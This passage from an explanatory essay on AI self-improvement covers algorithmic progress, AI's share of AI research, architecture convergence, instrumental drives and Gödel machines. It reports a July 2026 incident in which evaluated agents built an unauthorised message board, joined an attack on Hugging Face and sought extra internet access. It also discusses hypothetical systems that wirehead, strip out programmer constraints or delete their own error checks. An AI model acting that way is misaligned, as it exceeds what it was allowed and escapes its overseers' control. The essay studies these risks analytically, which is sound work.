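These exponents are invented, although Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for their transformers. Such extrapolations are also sensitive to small errors. If the true value of *q* were 0.095, an error of 5 per cent, the saving at 10²³ operations would be about 97-fold, less than half as large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the study on this point, noting that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations and that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller, the individual multipliers changed, but the first two rows of the table still accounted for most of the gain.

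A harder problem is that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale the way researchers have tuned transformers for years. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponents. A new design has the same disadvantage when compared with an established one, which has already benefited from thousands of small adjustments. A laboratory could reject a better architecture simply because nobody had yet made the small changes it needed.

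One invention can also look like a steady series of them if its efficiency gains grow with computing power. If developers kept training one modern type of transformer with ever more computing power and changed nothing else, its efficiency would grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the first might think researchers were making new discoveries every year. Computing power for notable models did grow about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent small algorithmic steps may have been the growing benefits of one large step.

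This affects growth models, such as those of Cunningham and colleagues, that are used to study whether AI research could speed itself up. Epoch AI argues that many such models attribute efficiency gains to research effort and leave out the contribution of larger training runs. If so, they overestimate how much adding researchers, human or artificial, would speed up progress without more computing power. But many of the models also assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, and Epoch AI thinks tenfold is more likely, which would make a software-driven explosion more probable. Epoch AI's author is now somewhat more sceptical of such an explosion than before, but does not rule it out.

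### How much came from better data

The total rate of progress is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated it at about threefold a year in 2024. In December 2025, using more recent models, they estimated sixfold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold across model families. The 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct amounts to about 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and it admits that the guess might change from one day to the next.

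Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers three estimates that all imply the required computing power halves every six to eight months. Two are for training a model and the third is for running one, so they don't confirm each other.

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, then DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, used its computing power about a million times more efficiently. Both models are transformers, so their designs don't look different enough to explain this gain. Epoch AI thinks much of it comes from better training data, a view it credits mainly to Beren Millidge. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* presents that view and argues against using "algorithmic progress" as a name for everything that extra computing power doesn't explain.

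Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They took one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on many combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text improved efficiency 12-fold and the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gains would give about 44-fold, but the joint gain was roughly 15-fold over the six years (1.57-fold a year), so here too the separate gains overlapped.

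This is compatible with the finding that one change of architecture outweighed everything else, because the comparison begins with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. The period therefore contains no change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers. Together, the two studies suggest that a new architecture can matter most over a long period that includes one, while better data can matter more than refinements of the network in the years between such changes. Most of the data work was incremental. Researchers collected more web pages, removed duplicates, and trained filters to predict which pages would help a model.

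Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the networks hardly mattered. Many changes were valuable because they let developers train much larger models without training failing, and a comparison of small models can't show that. Data quality may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb a lot of mediocre text. And filtering has a limit, because developers can only select so often from the same web pages.

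The record after 2023 is harder to sort into small steps and radical redesigns. Epoch AI cites estimates that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as ten times more training would. These models still use transformers, so the change to the network is small, but they changed how developers train models and how users run them, and many people in the field regard them as a new paradigm. Such training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, so this is another change whose value an early, small test could have missed.

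### What AI systems have contributed so far

People produced nearly all of these advances, but AI systems have begun to contribute. It helps to distinguish among adjustments to an existing design, searches within a space that people have defined, and new designs.

The faster matrix multiplication and improved chip circuits mentioned earlier are adjustments. Genewein and colleagues credit them to AlphaEvolve, a system from their own company, Google DeepMind, that evolves computer programs. A neural network that uses the new multiplication method gets the same product sooner, and nobody has to change the network's layout, though a mathematician might well call the method a discovery.

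Anthropic measures similar work with a test on training code. The company gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how inefficient the starting program was and isn't a speed-up of real training. Still, at least by the company's own measurements, AI has overtaken people at this kind of adjustment.

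In April 2026 Anthropic also reported a search in which AI had much more freedom. The problem was how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing power. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

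Choosing what to try next is closer to the skill a redesign needs. The result mentioned earlier, that Mythos Preview's suggestions beat those of researchers 64 per cent of the time, comes from 129 moments that Anthropic selected because the researcher then took an unhelpful direction. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held in everyday work, the AI's suggestions would be better more than half the time only if over two-thirds of researchers' decisions led in unhelpful directions. Another Claude model judged the suggestions, which is a further reason for caution.

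In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement at level 0 to full autonomy at level 5. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", a person gives a high-level instruction and supervises while the AI completes most of the task. Claude reached this level for 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work reached level 5, where the AI would also identify the problem.

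The index doesn't measure the size of the steps. An agent that leads a task could be repairing a data filter or trying a new kind of network, and the two would count alike if they took up the same share of the work. A 26 per cent share of the work also doesn't imply a 26 per cent share of the progress. Anthropic compiled the figures from internal records, including messages between staff. This may be more reliable than asking employees how much faster AI makes them, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. So far the figures come only from Anthropic, though Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data.

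OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month in a post on how its researchers use coding agents. Willison (2026) lists the post among the company's writings on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. People still define the tasks and set the priorities, so the system's work belongs with adjustments and searches.

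The companies made all of these measurements themselves, and most concern tasks that people had already defined. An agent could do all the engineering for an open-ended question and still reach a result that experts in the field would reject. A high score for running experiments may therefore be weak evidence of how well an AI would do at research nobody has defined for it.

None of these results is a new architecture for AI. The supervision experiment comes closest, since its agents had to invent a method, but people supplied the question and the measure of success.

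### Whether small steps will lead to new designs

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks AI will automate the small steps and leave new paradigms to people. In his essay on "lossy self-improvement", he agrees that models are already central to building their successors, but he expects friction to keep the process from accelerating indefinitely, so progress will look more linear than exponential. He writes that the industry will be "supercharged at hill climbing" but may still lack the ideas for new categories of AI, such as systems that keep learning during use.

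One of his reasons is that agents do best with a single number to improve, while the hardest part of building a leading model is improving many things at once without making any of them worse. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He remembers similar excitement, from around 2017 to 2022, about AutoML, a set of techniques for finding network designs and settings automatically, but AutoML did not change his own job.

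Another reason is that few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day for AI agents, though a researcher gains a great deal from directing three or four. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes this limit precisely. If AI cuts the time for nine-tenths of the work to nothing and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, research becomes ten times as fast, however many agents are added. A version of this has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

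Lambert expects models to move on from speeding up code to deciding on architectures, but he doubts they'll make discoveries comparable to reasoning models, which kept the transformer. His distinction is therefore between ideas the field already has and ideas it lacks, and a large change to a network could come from either.

Anthropic draws a more optimistic conclusion from a similar description of research. It accepts that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, but argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude now does this well. The LSTM comparison partly supports this argument, even though it attributes most of the progress to a single redesign. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs was about 77-fold at 2017 levels of computing power and several hundred-fold at 2023 levels. Someone had to invent the design, but most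 of the later benefit came only because engineers made ever larger training runs work.

Data would be an obvious place for automated research to begin. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in training data are the kind an automated researcher could find by training models on different collections and comparing the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

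AI might also find new designs by trying far more of them. Suppose each serious attempt at a new architecture has a 1 per cent chance of success. A field that makes 20 attempts a year has an 18 per cent chance of at least one success, while a field that makes 2,000 is almost certain to have one. This assumes the attempts are independent, but Lambert objects that copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas. If only 100 of the 2,000 attempts were truly different, the chance would be 63 per cent, which is still much higher than 18 per cent.

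Each attempt also has to use little enough compute that many can be run. The modern transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ operations, and a typical 2023 training budget would cover roughly 13 million runs of that size. In hindsight, then, the most important redesign in the record would have stood out in a very small test, although the test would have understated its value. This favours mass experimentation, but only for designs that someone has already thought of and tuned reasonably well. The transformer in this comparison had benefited from years of refinement.

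Other redesigns may be harder to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. A search that discarded everything that failed a small-scale test would never find them. Many other ideas look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI. Promising candidates therefore need bigger trials, and computing power limits how many can be run, however many ideas the agents produce. One writer for Epoch AI expects this bottleneck to be strong, but still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a single year.

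Mathematics shows what AI can do when checking is easy. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model generated in one batch and the company published in October 2026. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. If the proofs hold up, AI systems can produce new ideas in large numbers in at least one field. A proposed architecture can't be verified this way. The closest substitute is to train it at several sizes, measure whether its error falls faster than a transformer's as it grows, as in the LSTM comparison, and then do a larger run to see whether the trend continues.

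## Whether different starting designs would converge on one architecture

If AI systems begin to invent new architectures, those that start from different designs could become more different or end up alike. In 2015, Yampolskiy conjectured that all self-improving systems that aim for superintelligence will reach the same software architecture, whatever seed AI they started from. He called this RSI Convergence Theory and described it as an intuition drawn from a simple thought experiment.

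### Yampolskiy's argument

The argument takes up only a few sentences of his paper, and it is easier to test as a list of premises.

1. Intelligence has an upper limit.
2. Self-improving systems will eventually reach that limit, probably by different routes.
3. To become faster, a system at the limit will shrink its source code until it arrives at the smallest program with that level of ability.
4. Only one program is the smallest.

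If all four are true, every such system would end up running the same program. Yampolskiy grants that systems may not converge if intelligence has no limit, if many programs of maximum ability are equally short, or if the systems are not general intelligences and have adapted to different environments. He also suggests that a sufficiently smart system could deduce the final architecture at once from basic physics and the theory of program length, which would let it get there from any starting design in a single radical redesign.

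He expects the result to resemble AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI acts in an unknown world, and after each action it receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses about how the world works are all the computer programs that could have produced what it has observed so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

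Suppose only two programs fit the observations. The 10-bit program predicts a reward of 4 for turning left and nothing for turning right, and the 13-bit program predicts nothing for left and 20 for right. With weights of 8 and 1, left scores 32 and right scores 20, so AIXI turns left.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to know what every possible program does, including those that never finish. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, mentions a limited version that outperforms any other agent with a given time limit *t* and size limit *l*. Its computing time is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*, which is about 10³⁰ times *t* for a size limit of only 100 bits. AIXI also treats itself as separate from its world, so it can't consider that something might damage or alter it. A system that rewrites itself has to consider this all the time,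 so it would have to differ from AIXI at least in this way.

### Does intelligence have a limit?

Yampolskiy gives reasons for and against a limit to self-improvement. Physics limits how much any computer can calculate, and a program that has solved the game of checkers can't play it any better. But a pattern can always involve one more variable, so there is always a harder problem to solve.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018) makes this second point precise. A predictor here is a program that reads the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that it always gets wrong. Running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess produces such a sequence. For example, a predictor that first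 guesses 0 and then always repeats the last digit would get every digit of 101010… wrong, even though the pattern is simple. The program that generates such a sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor.

It follows that a powerful predictor has to be complex. A predictor needs at least about 1,000 bits to learn every sequence that a program of up to 1,000 bits can generate, and about 1,021 bits are enough. Both figures are accurate to within a fixed number of bits. A predictor that learns more sequences is always possible, but it has to be longer. On this measure, intelligence has no upper limit, which is one of the exceptions Yampolskiy grants.

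A real computer has finite memory, so only finitely many programs fit on it, and at least one of them does best on any given test. But adding memory lets more programs fit, so the best one may change. A self-improvement loop that includes chip production could keep adding memory for a long time.

Legg's result also makes it unlikely that the final architecture would be small and elegant. AIXI's definition can be short only because it doesn't have to be computable. Legg's theorem applies to predictors that learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, and a real system could work without learning them all. Even a very simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a long random string followed by endless zeros. But which patterns a system can ignore depends on its environment, so the best design would then depend on the environment too.

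### Would the smallest program win?

Short programs are often slow, so pressure for speed may not shrink a system's code as Yampolskiy expects. A few pages of code are enough to play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end, but such a program would not choose its first move within the lifetime of the universe. Pressure for speed has made practical chess programs much larger, partly because they store the results of earlier calculations.

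Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem describes an extreme case. As Hutter explains, some problems have no fastest algorithm, only an endless series of algorithms, each faster and longer than the last. On such a problem, a system under pressure for speed would move away from the smallest program and never settle on a final one. Blum's examples are artificial, though, and nobody has shown that the tasks that matter for intelligence have this property.

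Hutter found a partial way round the theorem, which gives Yampolskiy some support. Among programs that can be proved correct, a single program can be both nearly the shortest and nearly the fastest. It spends a tenth of its time searching through all possible proofs for faster programs, a tenth calculating how long those programs would take, and the rest running the fastest one found so far. For large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the best program with a provable, easily calculated time limit. But it also needs extra steps before it gets going, the same number for every input, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, so a real system would do better with a longer program that starts work at once.

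The fastest program also depends on the size of the task. Hutter's example is multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ steps, while a second method takes *c* × *n*^2.81, where *c* is a large constant. If *c* were 10, the second method would be faster only for tables with more than about 4,800 rows, and if *c* were 20, only for tables with more than about 180,000. Hutter wrote in 2002 that the standard method was faster at every size found in practice. Two self-improving systems that handled tasks of different sizes could therefore have good reason to keep different code.

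Even a system designed to seek the smallest program could not in general find it. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether a shorter one does the same job. Ruling out a shorter candidate means showing that it fails somewhere, and some candidates keep running with no sign of whether they will ever produce an answer. A system could keep finding shorter versions of itself without ever being able to confirm that it had reached the shortest. Two systems might therefore stop at different programs, each unable to find a shorter one.

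### Is the best program unique?

Exact ties are common if we count trivial differences. Swapping two instructions that don't affect each other gives a different program of the same length, but nobody would call it a different architecture.

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language. Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, but it can change which program is shortest. For example, program A might take 1,000 bits and program B 1,010 in one language, while A takes 1,015 and B 1,005 in another. AIXI has the same weakness because its weights depend on program length, so each choice of language defines a slightly different AIXI. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the main claims for AIXI's optimality depend on this choice.

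For real systems, hardware plays a similar role. A transformer suits chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once, and another design might be better on a chip with different strengths. A system in a data centre can also be larger and use more power than one in a small drone. Convergence would be more likely if all the systems could redesign their chips as well, because the best combination of hardware and software might then be the same for all of them. Convergence therefore seems most plausible for loops of the widest radius, which are also the slowest.

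### Why the starting point matters more when steps are small

Even if a single best architecture exists, a system that makes only small changes may not reach it, because it stays close to its starting design and may get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose six designs in a row score 50, 70, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A system that moves one place at a time and keeps only improvements will stop at 70 if it starts from 50, but will reach 100 if it starts from 60. If it could move up to three places at once, it could get from 70 to 80 and then to 100, so both starting points would lead to the same design.

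Small steps can lead to convergence if every starting design can reach the best one through an unbroken series of improvements. Otherwise, systems need redesigns large enough to bypass the worse designs in between. They also have to find the right redesigns, which is hard when a design can change in thousands of ways and most large changes do harm.

Evolution shows how features of a starting design can persist. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved eyes separately, and both have a lens that focuses an image on a retina. But in vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina, while in octopuses they run behind the cells. The two kinds of eye now do much the same job, but hundreds of millions of years of small changes have not removed this difference.

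Yampolskiy makes a similar point in his own paper. He notes that systems with positive feedback end up in an attractor, a state they can't leave, as the self-optimising compiler does. He also thinks the space of possible minds probably has stable attractors both below and above human intelligence. If there are several attractors, systems with different starting designs may settle in different ones.

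### Shared architectures and shared representations

Nearly all leading laboratories already build their language models from transformers. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017 and others adopted it, so its wide use is weaker evidence that progress tends to lead there than independent invention by several laboratories would be. The others had good reason to adopt it, since it far outperforms the LSTM at large scale. It has also remained in wide use despite years of attempts to replace it, which is some evidence that it is hard to beat, at least on present chips.

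*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) mentions two other reasons why AI systems become alike. Researchers share preferences, such as the wish to imitate human reasoning, and the "hardware lottery" favours designs that happen to suit the available computers. Both could make laboratories converge on a design that is not the best one.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is mainly about convergence in networks' representations rather than their architectures. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it turns that input into. Two networks with different architectures can still have similar representations, meaning that they place the same inputs close together. Huh and colleagues propose that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is named after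 Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

To test this, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each one, they listed the ten images that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then measured how far the lists overlapped. The lists overlapped more when the language model was better. But the overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched on average. Chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

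"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why neural networks' representations might converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. Yampolskiy reasons similarly that a best design exists, that capable systems reach it, and that a preference for simplicity narrows the options to one version.

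Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case, in which a network learns to judge whether two observations tend to occur together. In the best solution, the similarity of the two representations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of a ratio: how often the observations occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. If two events each occur 10 per cent of the time, they would occur together 1 per cent of the time by chance. If they actually occur together 4 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is ln 4, or about 1.39. If pictures and words both recorded every event without losing information, these statistics would be the same for both, so the ideal networks would agree. Real pictures and words don't meet this condition, since words can't fully convey an eclipse and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to draw.

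### Later tests of the Platonic hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Scores on some measures of the data's overall arrangement rise by chance when networks use longer lists of numbers. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, which raises scores for deeper networks because they offer more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the image–caption pairs to see what scores chance could produce, then corrected for them. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

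Even the agreement on neighbours is coarse, according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). In a set of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 per cent of the set, so two pictures of cars may count as neighbours simply because there are few cars. When the researchers enlarged the set to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow with the set. Recent language models also did not continue the original trend when the researchers measured their ability with reasoning tests.

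Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models agreed much more, with an overlap that stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. But models of the same kind also tend to have similar designs and overlapping training data, so it's hard to tell how much of this convergence comes from reality and how much from those similarities.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree mainly because some define agreement more strictly than others. Agreement on all distances is stricter than agreement on neighbours, because it guarantees that two models share the same neighbours, while models with the same neighbours can still differ on distances. They also found that correcting for chance can remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between agreement and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. A positive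 trend remained when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best-matching ones. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports agreement on a larger scale. It compares the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. Shi and colleagues also examined this evidence. About 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats the evidence from neighbours.

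Other researchers disagree about what the similarities mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation and calls for tests of how a system uses its representations in actual tasks.

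The safest conclusion is that capable networks learn some of the same broad categories. This gives Yampolskiy's theory little support, because networks do this without sharing an architecture. People also designed all of these networks, so the studies can't show which architectures systems would arrive at if they redesigned themselves.

### Shared aims and separate goals

Systems could also converge in what they try to do. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain "basic drives", tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. Whether a system wants to cure diseases or make paperclips, it can usually do more if it stays in operation, keeps its goal, gains resources and improves itself. These aims are instrumental, meaning that the system pursues them because they serve another goal. Omohundro also described drives towards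 efficiency, such as moving resources from parts of the system where they bring little improvement to parts where they bring more. So systems would plausibly seek efficient designs, but which designs are efficient depends on their tasks and hardware.

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence of such drives. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation set up an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate, pointed out that the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group, not just because it would help them cheat. The case shows that agents can develop instrumental aims that nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence that different designs would converge, because all the agents came from one company and were working on the same kind of task.

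Shared instrumental aims don't imply shared final goals, the things a system pursues for their own sake. According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. AIXI, for example, is defined to maximise a reward that comes from outside, and the definition leaves open what the reward is for. The same program would try to make paperclips if its reward depended on the number of paperclips in the world, or to cure patients if its reward depended on the number cured. The agent that Yampolskiy expects all systems to resemble can therefore pursue very different goals without changing its architecture.

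Developers can already train two transformers with the same architecture so that one refuses a dangerous request and the other carries it out. The difference is in their weights, so comparing the architectures would not reveal it.

Shrinking the code wouldn't remove such differences either. A system has to keep some description of its goal to continue pursuing it, and a complicated goal takes more space to describe than a simple one. Two systems could reduce everything else to the same minimal program and still differ in how they describe their goals.

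Goals might converge for other reasons. Yampolskiy thinks a system that becomes more rational is likely to remove constraints its programmers added, treating them as biases. In other work he concluded that sufficiently capable optimisers will "wirehead", or take control of their own reward signal instead of earning the reward. If so, very different systems might behave alike. But each would be protecting its own reward, so they could still compete for the same computers and electricity.

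### What convergence would mean for safety

Yampolskiy suggests that people could learn humanity's ultimate destiny, and even its purpose, by observing a converged system, because humanity may be moving more slowly towards the same point. This inference fails if one architecture can serve different goals. We could learn from the architecture how a system learns and plans, but not what it plans for. A system that makes paperclips and one that heals people would lead to very different futures, even if they had the same design.

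Knowing the end point could still help engineers look for weaknesses common to all systems of that design and build inspection tools that worked on each of them. They would have to do this before the systems arrived, though, and Legg's work suggests that would be difficult. He shows that there is a limit to how far anyone can analyse powerful predictors, because beyond a moderate level of complexity, mathematics runs into Gödel's incompleteness, which means that a given set of axioms can't prove some true statements. People would also have to deal with every earlier version, and those could differ greatly even if the final ones did not.

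Yampolskiy also expects convergence to produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agent in control of everything. But two systems with the same architecture and opposed goals would still be rivals. Neither could easily defeat the other, because neither would have a better design, so convergence could make a singleton less likely. If every system had the same architecture and also pursued the same outcome for the world, they might act together much like a single agent. A singleton could also arise without convergence, if one system gained a decisive lead and stopped the others from catching up.

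His most speculative conclusion is that converged systems could cooperate without contact, even across cosmic distances. Philosophers call this acausal cooperation, because neither side's action causes the other's. In a standard example, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Refusing scores higher whatever the other player does. But if both players are the same program with the same information, they will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 points each or 1 each. A program that takes this into account has a reason to cooperate.

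This is still possible when systems have different goals. The players in the example already do, since each cares only about its own points. But different goals make it harder, because a system can't predict what another will do from their common architecture alone. It would also need to know the other's goal, and perhaps its memories and circumstances, to tell what would count as cooperation.

Yampolskiy expects converged systems to run perfect simulations of each other, but he also notes that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, with none left to record the result. A perfect simulation of an equally large twin would have the same problem. The systems would have to reason from their similarity instead, which is easiest when they share both a design and a kind of goal. Even then, whether people benefited would depend on what the systems cooperated to bring about.

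## Proving a rewrite in advance or making changes that can be undone

When a self-improving system rewrites itself, it has to predict how the new version will behave, because that version will make all the later decisions. One solution is to prove beforehand that the new version will do better. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may replace all of its code at once if it first finds such a proof. The alternative is to make changes so small that the system can try them out and remove the bad ones. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) presents a prototype that works this way. Schmidhuber was one of its thirteen authors.

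### How the Gödel machine decides

A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the world. A proof searcher looks for proofs that a change to the software would be worthwhile. The machine's goal is a utility function, which in the standard case is the total reward it can expect from the present step *t* to the last step of its life, *T*:

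*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and E stands for the expected value given the state of the machine and its surroundings.

The searcher reasons from axioms, statements it accepts without proof. The axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what resources each action uses, which inputs count as reward and how the environment may behave. They also describe the initial software, including the searcher itself.

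The searcher tests programs that write proofs, instead of listing every possible proof. Each program *w* has a probability *P*(*w*), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase *i*, the searcher runs every program whose probability is at least 2^(−*i*), for up to 2^*i* × *P*(*w*) steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 1,024 in phase 13. A program with a probability of about one in a million doesn't get 1,024 steps until phase 30, and that phase can take about a billion steps in total.

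The machine changes itself when one of these programs produces a candidate for the new software and a proof of what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

*u*(switch to the candidate at time *t*₁) > *u*(keep the present software at time *t*₁)

If *t*₁ has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the candidate at *t*₁. The candidate may then rewrite everything, including the proof searcher. The proof can be completed without calculating either side of the inequality. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of one routine and takes almost no time to install, it may be easy to prove that the switch is worthwhile without knowing how much reward it will bring.

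Schmidhuber argues that a rewrite proved useful in advance can't trap the machine at a local optimum. If the machine keeps its present software, it continues searching, so the value of keeping that software already includes the value of any better candidate it would find later. Suppose switching to a candidate now would earn 100 units of reward, while further search would find one that earns 120, minus 5 lost to the delay. Waiting would earn 115, so the target theorem, which states that switching now is better, is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. A search that accepted every improvement would switch to the first candidate immediately.

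This guarantee compares a rewrite only with what this searcher would find in its remaining lifetime, so it doesn't rule out a far better design that the searcher would never reach. It also covers only the rewrites the machine makes. In the earlier example of six designs in a row, a Gödel machine that started at 50 might stay there forever because it could not prove that 70 was better.

### What the proof takes for granted

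The proof must account for both the immediate effect of a rewrite and every later rewrite that the new software might make, because utility is counted to the end of the machine's life. The machine may even change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the current one. It therefore can't adopt a new goal just because the rewards would be easy to get.

But the proof doesn't show that the present goal is a good one. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the highest reward comes from repeating one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible. The machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. He also suggests that a machine with a lifetime of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. Both changes are improvements by the machine's own measure,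 and the proof for building hardware would be just as valid if people needed those resources. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, are sceptical about the safety of proof-based systems because such a system might perfect itself to serve a utility function that was flawed from the start.

The axioms can also be wrong. If they state that the computer's memory never makes errors, the machine could prove that its error-checking code wastes time and delete it. The proof would be valid, but the first faulty bit could corrupt the program. Schmidhuber proposes stating the axioms as probabilities, since all physical hardware makes mistakes. This works for the kinds of mistake the designers have thought of. Bas Steunebrink, who also worked on AERA, told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, that designers can't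 foresee every environment an agent will meet, so a proof that holds in a controlled setting may not apply outside it.

Useful proofs are also very hard to find. The search is slower than the best proof-writing program by a factor of up to roughly 1/*P*(*w*). Schmidhuber calls the search optimal because this factor stays the same as problems get harder, but the factor can be enormous. If programs are built from 16 kinds of instruction and the shortest useful one has 25 instructions, the factor is 16²⁵, or about 10³⁰. Nivel and colleagues argue that programmers would need tremendous foresight to supply powerful enough axioms, and that otherwise the search would never finish in practice. They knew of no working Gödel machine in 2013, and Der Spiegel still described the proofs as extremely difficult in 2026.

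Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limits, because if no proof exists, they can't find one either. But people often improve programs without a proof, by making a change and seeing whether it helps. AI systems have recently become much better at writing formal proofs, which may make proofs easier to find. They can do this in mathematics because a conjecture comes with exact definitions, but nobody has written comparable axioms that describe what a network with billions of weights will do for the people who use it.

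### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

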